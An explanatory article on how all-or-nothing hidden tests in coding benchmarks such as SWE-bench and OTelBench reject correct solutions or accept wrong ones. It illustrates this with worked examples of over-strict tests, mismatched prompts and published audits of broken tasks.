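# Strict pass-or-fail grading of engineering tasks: how it misjudges AI models, and how to design graded alternatives

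## How an engineering benchmark turns work into a pass or a fail

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, which lets researchers compare models with one another and over time. Engineering benchmarks take their tasks from the daily work of people who build and run software, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or finding out why a service is slow. The model usually works as an agent, which means it can open files, run commands and change code over many steps before it submits a result. In most engineering benchmarks, a program then runs a set of tests on the result and reports a pass or a fail.

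Deciding whether a solution passes is hard because an engineering task rarely has a single correct answer. Two competent programmers will often fix the same bug with different code, and both fixes may work. The score therefore depends on how well the tests separate working code from broken code, including working code that the benchmark's developers didn't anticipate.

### From a GitHub issue to a single bit

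Much of the field follows the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project report bugs as "issues". A developer who has a fix submits it as a "pull request", a set of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. A script split each pull request by file path. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, automated checks that grade a submission and that the model never sees. All other changes became the reference solution, or gold patch, which is the repair the benchmark treats as correct. The researchers then ran each pull request's tests without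 the reference solution and again with it, and discarded any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing.

The hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is applied, so they check whether the repair works. Pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without the reference solution, so they check whether the repair has broken anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

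One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the code that triggered the crash. The model receives this report and a copy of the repository (all the project's files) from before the repair. It looks for the fault, edits the code and submits a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The grading program installs a clean copy of the old repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The new fail-to-pass check is a single line that gives `kernS` the expression from the report and compares the result with 2x/(x − 1).

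OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team kept after software developers screened the original collection for unclear issues and unfair tests. In this example, the issue shows what goes wrong, and the test checks that same case however the programmer fixed it.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure, and a patch that the program cannot apply scores zero. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

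This last step discards a good deal of information. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish six outcomes for a patch that applies cleanly. It may resolve the issue fully or partly, in either case with or without breaking something else, or it may change nothing the tests can detect, or leave the code worse than before. Only a full resolution that breaks nothing else earns a point, and the other five outcomes score zero. *IDE-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, records a task on which three models passed 91.7 percent of the tests in each of five attempts and still scored zero. The models probably did the core of the work correctly and failed on output formatting or an edge case.

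The all-or-nothing rule has a sound basis, since a repair that stops one crash but causes another is no use to a maintainer, and a partial score could make it look nearly finished. But the rule also means that failing any single test fails the whole repair. If 51 tests are fair and the fifty-second requires an arbitrary detail, a repair without that detail fails even if it passes the other 51.

### Literal exact match and its wider form

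The strictest grader uses literal exact match, comparing a model's output with a stored answer character by character. It can therefore reject an answer that differs only in rounding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models reproduce the results of published research. The grader penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

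Unit tests of the SWE-bench kind look quite different, since they run the submitted code and examine what happens. They can still amount to exact matching in a wider sense, if they accept only one particular name, format or count where the task leaves the choice open. A small invented task shows how. The prompt reads: "Write a function that takes a list of page requests, with their durations in milliseconds, and returns a short report of those slower than half a second, as a list of text lines." One programmer writes five lines:

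```python
def slow_requests(timings):
    report = []
    for path, ms in timings:
        if ms > 500: report.append(f"{path}: {ms} ms")
    return report
```

Another writes five different ones:

```python
def find_slow(timings):
    slow = [(path, ms) for path, ms in timings if ms > 500]
    report = [f"Slow requests: {len(slow)}"]
    report += [f"{path} took {ms / 1000:.2f} s" for path, ms in slow]
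    return report
```

Given a request for `/cart` that took 812 milliseconds and one for `/home` that took 95, the first function returns the line "/cart: 812 ms". The second returns the heading "Slow requests: 1" followed by "/cart took 0.81 s". Both satisfy the prompt. A third programmer might merge repeated requests for the same page into one line showing the longest time, which would also be reasonable.

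Now suppose that the first programmer's version is the reference solution, and that its author wrote the hidden test:

```python
from report import slow_requests

def test_report():
    timings = [("/cart", 812), ("/home", 95)]
    assert slow_requests(timings) == ["/cart: 812 ms"]
```

The second function fails at the import because its name differs from the one the test expects. If it were renamed, it would still fail because its wording and unit don't match. If those were corrected too, it would fail because the extra heading makes two lines where the test allows one. None of these three requirements appears in the prompt. They are part of the test contract, which is everything a submission must match to pass the hidden tests, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

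Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They tried to exclude tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the reference solution introduces, because such names are usually arbitrary and even a human developer might be unable to guess them. Their filter searched the test logs for the errors that missing names produce, but it missed some cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in which the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions. A filter for missing names also can't catch tests that require an output format the issue doesn't specify. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The issue asks that a date field stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but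 the test requires the field to return the exact string "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

### Two kinds of grading error

A grader can fail a correct submission, which is a false rejection, or pass a wrong or incomplete one, which is a false acceptance. The test for the slow-request report makes both errors.

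| | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Submission is correct** | Right verdict: `slow_requests` as above | **False rejection**: `find_slow`, a working report under another name and in another layout |
| **Submission is wrong or incomplete** | **False acceptance**: `slow_requests` with the limit mistyped as 800, which the test misses because its only slow request took 812 ms | Right verdict: a version that lists every request, fast or slow |

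The same short test is too strict about layout and too lax about the one number that matters, which shows that a benchmark can be very strict without being thorough.

Other writers call a false rejection a false negative. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term for a patch that the automated grader fails but a maintainer would merge. For its main analysis, METR assumed that SWE-bench Verified produces no false negatives and called the assumption fairly reasonable. OpenAI's audit of the tasks that its o3 model often failed, published about two weeks earlier, makes that assumption doubtful. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also found overly strict tests in the newer SWE-Bench Pro. False acceptances are common too. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed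 SWE-bench Verified.

The two errors push a score in opposite directions. Let c be the share of submissions that are really correct, r the share of correct submissions that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong ones that they accept. The reported pass rate is then

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a.

With invented values of c = 0.8, r = 0.1 and a = 0.4, the reported rate is 0.72 + 0.08, or 80 percent, which matches the true share. Yet 16 percent of the individual grades are wrong. Half of these errors are correct work that failed, and half are incorrect work that passed. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the individual grades are correct.

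The errors also differ in how easily a reviewer can prove them. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. A failing patch proves nothing by itself, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, because the patch may be wrong or the test may have rejected a correct one. Someone has to check the patch against the issue, which is written in ordinary, often imprecise language.

### Why exact grading is popular

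Strict tests persist mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but says it lacks nuance and can fail valid solutions that differ from the expected one. A language model acting as judge costs more than code, can give different marks to the same work, and needs calibration against human graders. Human experts are slow and expensive.

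Another advantage of the SWE-bench design was that the tests already existed. Developers had written them for their own projects, so Jimenez and colleagues could collect thousands of tasks with little manual work and keep adding new ones. Human review takes far more work. To screen 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used 93 software developers and had three of them label each task. That took more than 5,000 labels just to check the tests, without grading any model's code.

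Tests should also be repeatable, so that two laboratories running them on the same patch get the same result without having to trust each other's judges. This requires running the tests in the same environment. OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version, regardless of the patch. SWE-bench now supplies each task with a Docker image, a packaged environment with the right version of the project already installed. This makes the results more consistent, but it doesn't fix tests that check for the wrong thing.

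### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineering includes keeping software running after the code is written. The evidence for this work is telemetry, the data that a running system emits about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for such data, and its *Observability primer* describes three main forms. A log is a timestamped message, such as a note that the server started to handle a request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as requests per second or the share of requests that failed. A trace records one request's path through the system.

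To see how a trace works, suppose a customer opens the checkout page of an online shop. The request reaches a service named Frontend, which needs product details, so it calls a second service, Product Catalog. Frontend gives the request a trace ID, a long identifier unique to that request, and opens a span, the record of one timed operation. When it calls Product Catalog, it sends the trace ID and the ID of its own span. Product Catalog opens a second span with the same trace ID and records Frontend's span as the parent. An engineer can later match the two spans to the same request and see which service took the time. Log messages can carry the same IDs.

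Knowing where a call between services came from can change a diagnosis. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, calls for product details take 300 milliseconds on average, which looks unremarkable. But the calls made when a customer adds something to the cart take 130 milliseconds, while those made at checkout take 1,703. The slow checkout calls aren't apparent from the overall average because they make up only 40 of the 370 calls per second.

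The people who work with this evidence are often site reliability engineers, or SREs. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's SRE book, describes them as software engineers who run a service and write software to replace the manual parts of that work. They are responsible for the service's availability and speed, and they monitor it, plan its capacity, manage changes to it and respond when it breaks. Google limits this operational work to half of their time and reserves the rest for engineering.

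Part of that engineering is instrumentation, the code that makes a service emit spans. A grader can check many details of the output, including each span's name, each span's parent, and the number of traces. Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry* (2026) introduced OTelBench, which tests models on instrumentation. In one of its tasks, a test program makes three web requests on behalf of a user, and the expected result is two traces.

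## A worked case: tests for adding tracing code to small services

OTelBench is small enough to examine test by test. Quesma gave 14 models 23 tasks in 11 programming languages, with three attempts per task, for a total of 966 runs and $522 in model fees. In a typical task, the agent works in a Linux terminal and has to make a service of around 300 lines emit traces. Some tasks also require logs.

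On Quesma's public leaderboard, *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 29 percent of its runs, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 26 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 22 percent. The 14 models tested were current in January 2026, and the leaderboard lists none newer, so these scores don't describe what AI can do now. The tests still show how a strict grader handles a task with several reasonable answers.

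In Quesma's task-by-task results, Opus 4.5 passed 20 of 69 runs, which gives the 29 percent. It passed every run on five tasks, some runs on three, and none on the other 15. Those 15 include all six tasks on context propagation, the passing of trace and span IDs from one service to the next. In its press release, Quesma (2026) called context propagation "an insurmountable barrier for most models" and compared the 29 percent with the 80.9 percent that Opus 4.5 scored on SWE-bench. Whether the results support this depends on what the tests count as a failure.

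### Three requests and the number of traces

One of the six context tasks uses a client and a server in Go, and its test requires the result to have exactly two trace IDs. GLM-4.7 passed one of its three runs, and the other 13 models never passed. Quesma reports that models often produced one trace ID, which it attributes to too much propagation, or three or more, which it attributes to too little.

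The earlier three-request example fits this task and shows where the number two comes from. A client posts a search, receives a token, and uses it to fetch the results. It then requests results with an invalid token, and the server should return a 404 error. Quesma treats the search and the first fetch as one user action and the failed fetch as another. It considers this division obvious from the code, because the client has a separate block for each action.

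Competent code can still produce one, two or three trace IDs from these requests. A span shares its parent's trace ID, and a span without a parent starts a new trace. Tracing libraries usually open a span for every web request automatically. In OpenTelemetry's *HTTP Example*, which instruments a small Python client, the request's span has no parent. If a client makes three such requests with no other span open around them, it produces three traces.

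To get two, the programmer has to open a span around each user action. In outline, the Go code looks like this:

```go
ctx, span := tracer.Start(context.Background(), "search and fetch")
token := search(ctx, query)
fetch(ctx, token)
span.End()

ctx, span = tracer.Start(context.Background(), "fetch, invalid token")
fetch(ctx, "invalid")
span.End()
```

`context.Background()` returns an empty context, so each of the two outer spans starts a new trace. If the programmer passes `ctx` instead when starting the second outer span, that span becomes a child of the first, which has already ended, and the whole run has a single trace ID. A programmer can also create a single trace on purpose by opening one span around the entire run.

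In all of these versions, the server can receive the client's context correctly. If it can't, the count changes again. According to Google Cloud's tracing guide, a Go program must call `SetTextMapPropagator` before OpenTelemetry will pass context in the standard format. Without that call, the server gets no trace ID and starts a new trace for each of the three requests, in addition to the client's traces.

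| Spans the client opens | Trace IDs if the server receives the context | Trace IDs if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One around the whole run | 1 | 4 |
| One around each user action | 2 | 5 |
| Only one per request | 3 | 6 |
| None | (no context to send) | 3 |

The last column contains real defects, since an engineer could no longer follow a request from client to server. OpenTelemetry's documentation allows a service to ignore context from senders it doesn't trust, because an attacker could forge the context, but that exception doesn't apply here because the task asks for propagation.

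The outcomes in the middle column are harder to judge. There is good support for two traces, because OpenTelemetry's *Load Generator*, which simulates customers in the project's demonstration shop, opens a separate span for each user action. But three traces is also defensible. The documentation of Effect, a TypeScript library, defines a trace as the path of requests made "by an application or end-user". By this definition, the user in Quesma's example makes two requests and the application makes three. With three traces, an engineer loses the link between the search and the fetch that followed it, but each trace still accurately records one request.

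A single trace is a defect if it comes from a leftover context, because it joins two unrelated actions. If it comes from a deliberate span around a short test program, it is a debatable choice, though it would be a bad one in a client that runs all day and serves many users.

The number of trace IDs alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Three trace IDs may mean that the client and server are properly linked on every request, or that the client has no tracing at all. Two trace IDs can also be wrong, for instance if the search has its own trace and both fetches share the other. Quesma's tests also check span names, parent-child relationships and propagation, which may catch that kind of wrong grouping. But a properly linked run with three traces still fails, because a submission has to pass the count too.

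This weakens the conclusion in the press release. A model can pass context correctly on all three requests and still fail because it divided the client's work differently. In that case the test measures where the model placed the start and end of a user action.

The rule of two also applies in C++, Java and Rust. Across these languages and Go, models passed three of 168 runs. Quesma reports that GLM-4.7 passed once in Go and once in C++, and GPT-5.2 passed once in Quesma's *Rust Distributed Context Propagation*. GLM-4.7 was eighth on the leaderboard, with 13 percent, and failed all three of its runs on a more basic Go tracing task that half of the models passed every time. If the count were a good measure of tracing skill, the stronger models should have done better on it. With so few passes, though, chance could explain which models got them.

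### A limit of six spans, and an extra trace at start-up

The test for a second Go task allows at most six spans. The model has to trace a search workflow, covering only the essential web operations. Quesma's *Go Workflow Tracing* lists these as the client's workflow, its requests and the server's handlers. All 14 models failed every run. The sample error shows a submission with 11 spans, and the extra ones were around internal functions such as `process_query` and `lookup_token`.

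Quesma's defence is that the task explicitly asks for minimal instrumentation. By that standard, a submission with 11 spans did ignore an instruction, and a maintainer who had asked for less could fairly send it back. The exact limit is harder to justify, because how strict it is depends on how many requests the client makes. A search and one fetch need five spans: one for the workflow, two for the client's requests and two for the server's handlers. If the client also makes the request with the invalid token, the same careful pattern produces seven spans, or eight with a workflow span for each action, and it fails.

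A model that exceeds the limit of six spans has broken a rule only if the prompt states that limit. If the prompt just says "minimal", a submission with seven spans has followed its instructions as well as anyone could. Extra spans also do a different kind of harm from a merged trace. They take up storage and clutter the display, but they don't give a false picture of the request, and an engineer looking into slow searches might find one around `lookup_token` useful.

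The Java version of the context task is the clearest case of mismatch. The client runs two workflows, one with a valid token and one with an invalid token, and the test again requires two trace IDs. No model passed. Quesma notes that models produced three because their programs created an extra trace at startup. That trace leaves the two user actions intact and separate, and an engineer could ignore the additional entry each time the program starts. The task asks for minimal tracing, which counts somewhat against the extra trace, but a grader that looked at the two workflows would have found them traced correctly.

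It's uncertain how many of the 42 Java runs failed in this way. In its blog post, Quesma attributes the zero for Java as a whole to "build issues", and a program that doesn't build emits no traces. Quesma also lists GPT-5.2 Codex's Java runs at an average cost of $0.00 and an average time of 121 minutes, and gives the same zero cost for that model on the PHP, Python and Rust context tasks. The model may never have answered, or the accounting may have failed. If the model never answered, 12 of its 69 runs don't measure its ability.

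Java's score of zero also depends on which tasks Quesma scored. The registry of Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, lists 26 tasks under *otel-bench*, but the results cover only 23. Two of the three missing tasks are Java tasks labelled "simple" and "advanced". In C++, the best-scoring language at 37 percent, all but one of the passes came from tasks with those labels.

### What the prompts say and what the tests check

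A test can be fair even if its prompt is short. The prompt Quesma published for the basic Go tracing task mentioned above has only four requirements. The instrumentation should follow conventions and good practice, it must match the business domain of the services, the traces must go to the address given by a standard environment variable, and the code must use a recent version of the OpenTelemetry software. The prompt doesn't specify span names or the number of traces. Even so, in Quesma's *Go Microservices Tracing*, seven of the 14 models passed all three runs, probably because the tests stayed close to what most sensible solutions produce.

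Other prompts match their tests less well, at least according to NitpickLawyer, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. In the thread *OTelBench*, which stared (2026) opened on 29 January, NitpickLawyer compared some of the instruction files with the tests. The commenter wrote that the instructions for the Python microservices task contain nothing about naming, yet the test checks for the patterns "order", "stock" and "gateway".

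The complaint is fair in principle, but this example supports it less than it seems to. Those three words are the names of the services in the Go and Erlang versions of the same exercise, so a programmer would probably use them without being told. The results in Quesma's *Python Microservices Instrumentation* fit this reading. Two models passed every run, and five more passed at least one. Quesma lists the common failures as missing log entries, broken build commands and lost context in asynchronous code, and does not mention names.

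NitpickLawyer's second example is more serious. The instructions for the Python context task tell the model to be very minimal and to add no spans for business calls, but the next line describes the goal as a "business kind of transaction". The success criteria include linking operations correctly and working out from the code which ones are essential. The model therefore has to use judgement, but its work is passed or failed against a fixed expected structure. No model passed this task, so the 15 percent that Quesma reports for Python comes entirely from the microservices task.

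A version number raises a similar issue. Quesma's *Go Microservices Instrumentation* describes a task in which the model must use version 1.39.0 of the OpenTelemetry software, and lists this requirement among the common causes of failure. The check is fair if the prompt names the version, but if it asks only for a "recent" one, as the prompt for the tracing-only task does, a model that chose 1.38 would fail over an unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 passed all three runs, so a model could at least find or guess the required version.

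### The objection on Hacker News

In stared's thread, a user called the_duke asked whether the tests are so specific that small mismatches fail a submission, or whether the models get the instrumentation categorically wrong. The same user objected that an instruction to follow standard OpenTelemetry patterns leaves many options open. Another user, ripped_britches, asked why the second fetch should be a separate trace, since the user might be clicking on a different result of the same search, and added that the answer wasn't obvious "to me as a human".

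These are forum comments, and nobody in the thread reports having rerun a task. They show that some programmers read the scenario differently from Quesma, which is relevant to whether a competent engineer would infer the two traces, but they don't show how many runs failed for that reason. Quesma chose tasks it considered easy for a site reliability engineer, but its blog post gives no results from human engineers. A commenter who works as a site reliability engineer denied that adding OpenTelemetry is simple. Giving the same prompts to a few engineers would have provided better evidence than the thread does.

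The_duke also proposed a different task, in which the model gets the traces, logs and source code and has to find and fix the bug. This helps with grading because developers who plant the fault themselves know where it is, and the model's choice of names or trace boundaries doesn't affect whether it found the fault. Several diagnosis benchmarks work similarly, though they have grading problems of their own. But the proposed task wouldn't test whether a model can add tracing code. Someone has to make a service emit traces before anyone can read them, and a model that diagnoses faults well may still be poor at that.

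Quesma's argument starts from this need for reliable traces. In its example, the search takes 47 milliseconds, the successful fetch 31 and the failed fetch 18. Separate traces show one action that succeeded in about 78 milliseconds and another that failed in 18, but a merged trace shows a single action of about 96 milliseconds that ended in an error. An engineer looking for failures during an outage would then pull up a search that had worked, and would find errors in every trace instead of in half of them. If the same leftover context persisted in a busy service, it could link requests from unrelated customers.

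Quesma adds that many submissions compiled but produced malformed traces. A faulty trace may go unnoticed until an incident, when someone relies on it. So a grader has to examine the telemetry and be able to fail code that runs without errors.

That is a good argument against a lenient test, but it doesn't justify requiring exactly two traces. A test aimed at the harm Quesma describes would check that the failed fetch and the successful search are in separate traces, and that each request's client and server spans share a trace. It would reject the merged trace and accept the start-up trace in Java. Whether it should also require the search and the first fetch to share a trace depends on whether the prompt asks for one trace per user action. A redesigned tracing test, discussed later, takes this approach.

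### Telling inability from mismatch

Any fair grader would fail some of these solutions. In Quesma's *Erlang Microservices Instrumentation*, models requested package versions that don't exist, and the build stopped with an error that the package wasn't in any repository. Other clear failures are solutions in which the server never receives the client's context, the service doesn't write log entries that the prompt requested, or a leftover context merges separate user actions.

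Three properly linked traces, a trace at start-up, or a seventh span under an unstated limit of six may only reflect a different reading of the task. A third group of failures is not evidence about the models. Quesma notes on its page for a simplified Go tracing task that the environment "is broken and needs fixing". All 14 models scored zero on that task, and its 42 runs are still among the 966 counted. In the results, they look the same as the 42 failures on the task with the span limit.

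The published figures show that the strict counts can explain at most 15 of Opus 4.5's 49 failed runs. Those 15 were on the five tasks with a fixed trace count or a span limit. Three others were on the broken task, and 31 were on other tasks. If the tests wrongly rejected all 15, which is unlikely, counting them as passes would raise the model's score from 29 percent to 51 percent (35 out of 69).

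Run logs would narrow this down a good deal if they included, for each failed run, every span the program emitted and the check that the run failed. A reviewer could then place every failed Go run in the table above and see, for example, whether three trace IDs came from three linked requests or from a client without tracing. The reviewer could also see what happened in the Java builds and in the runs that cost nothing. Harbor lets anyone who reruns the benchmark view each step the agent took.

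OTelBench also does not yet include reference solutions, according to Quesma's repository. Every SWE-bench task has at least one answer known to pass, but OTelBench has no known passing answer for the tasks that every model failed, including all those in Java, Ruby, Swift and Erlang. A reference solution would prove that a task can be passed, but its author may know what the test checks. To find out whether the test is fair, Quesma would also need solutions from a few engineers who had seen only the prompt.

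## How hidden tests come to reject correct solutions

Quesma designed OTelBench's tests for the benchmark. Benchmarks like SWE-bench instead take their tests from merged pull requests, where a developer wrote them to confirm one particular change, not as a standard for every other solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) gives this as a reason such tests can be overly strict.

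These tests are harmless in the project they were written for. A developer who has just written a helper function can call it by name in the test, and one who has just written an error message can check for its exact wording. The developer's own code passes, and the test will fail if somebody later breaks that code. The same test becomes unfair when a benchmark runs it on code by a programmer who never saw the helper or the message.

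In one task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a user noticed that a function accepts an argument named `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the argument work. The maintainers decided to phase it out instead, and settled on the wording of a warning while discussing the pull request. The hidden test requires that exact warning, including the number of the release that will drop support for `copy`, but the model receives the user's question without the discussion. OpenAI used this task in 2024 to explain why it was screening SWE-bench.

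Tests written specially for a benchmark can have the same flaw if their author works from the reference solution. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers inspected the extra tests they had generated for SWE-bench Verified and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

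### Names, types and wording

In the Pylint task, a correct solution can fail only because it has no function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. The issue asks for a change to Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, so that the diagrams show the types programmers write next to their variables, as in `a : String`. The reference solution puts part of this work into `get_annotation`, and a hidden test file imports that function before its tests begin. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. OpenAI notes that many valid solutions fail this way.

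Tests can also depend on how a function delivers its result. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task from the Azure Linux Agent in which the `waagent -help` text omits the `-show-configuration` option. The obvious fix is to add the option to the text that `usage()` prints. But the reference solution also changed `usage()` to return its text, and the hidden test searches the returned value. A patch that only prints the corrected text fails, even though users can now see the missing option.

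Aggarwal and Hu examined a Django task to restore the HTML attribute `maxlength` to the username field in a login form. The test checks the value stored inside the program, which must be the integer 255. Some patches store the text "255", as one of Django's own field types does, and fail even though they produce exactly the same HTML. When Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the HTML, 22 of the 23 failed patches they reran passed.

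Tests that require exact wording cause similar failures. In a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, the issue asks for an error message that tells the user which required columns are missing, but the test accepts only one particular sentence. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) lists this as the only task in SWE-bench Verified whose test requires an exact text or value missing from the issue. That count looks too low, since the Django test for the string "0-0-0" is in the same 500 tasks and seems to fit the paper's definition.

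Reviewers can easily overlook this kind of fault. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports that human annotators labelled tests as adequate even though they checked for error messages that the task descriptions never specified. One likely reason is that the reference solution passes the test, so nothing looks wrong until a reviewer thinks of a different solution.

### Work that the prompt never mentions

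Developers often fix several things in one pull request, while the benchmark's prompt describes only one of them. SymPy, the algebra library, has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the solution x = 0 whenever a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, so a and 0⁵ both leave no remainder when divided by p.

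A short check for this case would resolve the report. However, the pull request behind the task also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the two issues they had not been shown.

In the Pylint case, a programmer who knew the name `get_annotation` could satisfy the test in seconds, but one who knew about the other two SymPy issues would still have to do more mathematics. The extra behaviour is useful and the tests for it may be good, but they belong to a larger task than the one in the prompt.

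Wang and colleagues read the issue, the pull request and the related discussions for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found 22 tasks in which the pull request went beyond the issue, including one from the documentation tool Sphinx that also closed three issues. In another 18, people completed or changed the request in later discussion. In one of these, the original description was not enough for a SymPy maintainer, who had to ask the reporter for example code that contained key information. The benchmark gives the model only the original description.

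### Prompts that contradict the tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) addresses missing information by giving each task a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where relevant, an interface section that names the classes and functions the tests expect. This should prevent failures like the one in Pylint. But somebody has to write a second, more detailed description of the reference solution, which can be wrong.

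One such task concerns a method named `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, which writes entries from a book's table of contents as lines of text. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives its source as the OpenLibrary project. The prompt specifies the output down to the individual space and includes examples. Here is one of them, followed by the line that the hidden test expects:

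```text
Prompt:  " | Chapter 1 | 1"
Test:    "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

The test expects two spaces before the first vertical bar, but the prompt shows one, so a model that follows its instructions will fail. This is worse than an unstated requirement, which a model might still meet by chance.

A hidden test can contradict even an issue that nobody has added to. A Pylint user asked the project to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard, which puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The reference solution and the test both use the cache directory instead. None of the 30 leading submissions studied by Aggarwal and Hu passed. After Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the test, all 30 passed, including one that used the location named in the issue. But the relaxed test was too lenient, because it would also have accepted an unsuitable folder such as `/tmp/pylint`.

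### One stored answer where many are valid

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, includes one with a clear prompt but an incorrect test. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes the problem, which gives the program a positive integer N and asks for any pair of positive integers (A, M) such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M.

A simple general solution is A = N + 1 and M = N². Expanding (N + 1)ⁿ gives 1 + nN plus terms that are all multiples of N². So (N + 1)ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of N² exactly when nN is, which happens exactly when n is a multiple of N. The smallest such n is N, as required.

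For N = 1, this method returns (2, 1). That answer is correct, as is every pair (A, 1), because every integer is a multiple of 1. The grader accepts only (20250126, 1), so a program that returns any other pair fails, even if it proves its answer correct. The number 20250126 looks like a date, 26 January 2025, and nothing in the problem would lead a solver to it.

Gabor and colleagues found that nine of the 154 hard problems they used (about 6 percent) were faulty. In some, the expected answer follows a rule that a solver might guess, such as taking the smallest valid answer. In others, the expected answer is arbitrary, or the test data break the rules in the problem statement, for example by giving 0 where the statement requires a positive integer. There may be more faulty problems, because the researchers used a model to find seven of the nine and came across the other two while reviewing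 runs.

### Faults in the grading program

A correct patch can also fail when the prompt and the tests are both sound. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and the largest group, 247 tasks, had defects in the grading program or its environment. In 16 of those, the list of required tests named an entire test file, so an unrelated test that fails now and then could cause a correct patch to be rejected. In another task, the environment lacked security software, so the grading program skipped the relevant test and counted it as a failure.

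Although 247 tasks needed changes, that number doesn't measure how often a correct patch had failed. Many of the repairs only narrowed the set of tests the program runs. Still, a reviewer who reads only the prompt and the test code would miss these faults, because they appear when the program runs.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be free of such problems. In the 2024 screening, developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three raters gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question. By that standard, 38.3 percent of the screened tasks had a vague description and 61.1 percent had potentially unfair tests.

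OpenAI published an audit of the resulting benchmark on 23 February 2026. It ran its o3 model 64 times on the 500 tasks and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and an additional team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5 percent had over-strict tests, which OpenAI then called "narrow" tests.
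- 18.8 percent had tests for functionality that the description didn't specify, which it called "wide" tests.
- 5.1 percent had other problems.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. That is about 82 faulty tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16 percent. The true share is probably higher than that, because the tests for a task that o3 solved every time may still reject a different correct solution.

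Other studies confirm that the faults are concentrated in the hardest tasks. Using the records of 131 coding agents, Wang and colleagues found that the issue and the pull request didn't match in 41.2 percent of the tasks that no agent had solved, but in only 5.7 percent of those that more than 100 agents had solved. Selection explains only part of this pattern. Larger changes also involve more decisions, and a test can require something arbitrary for each one. Aggarwal and Hu found over-strict tests in 13 percent of the tasks that take a developer less than 15 minutes, and in 58 percent of those that take more than an hour.

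In February, OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Its second audit, in July, examined that benchmark and this time began with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, inspecting the project's code and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers studied each task and formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

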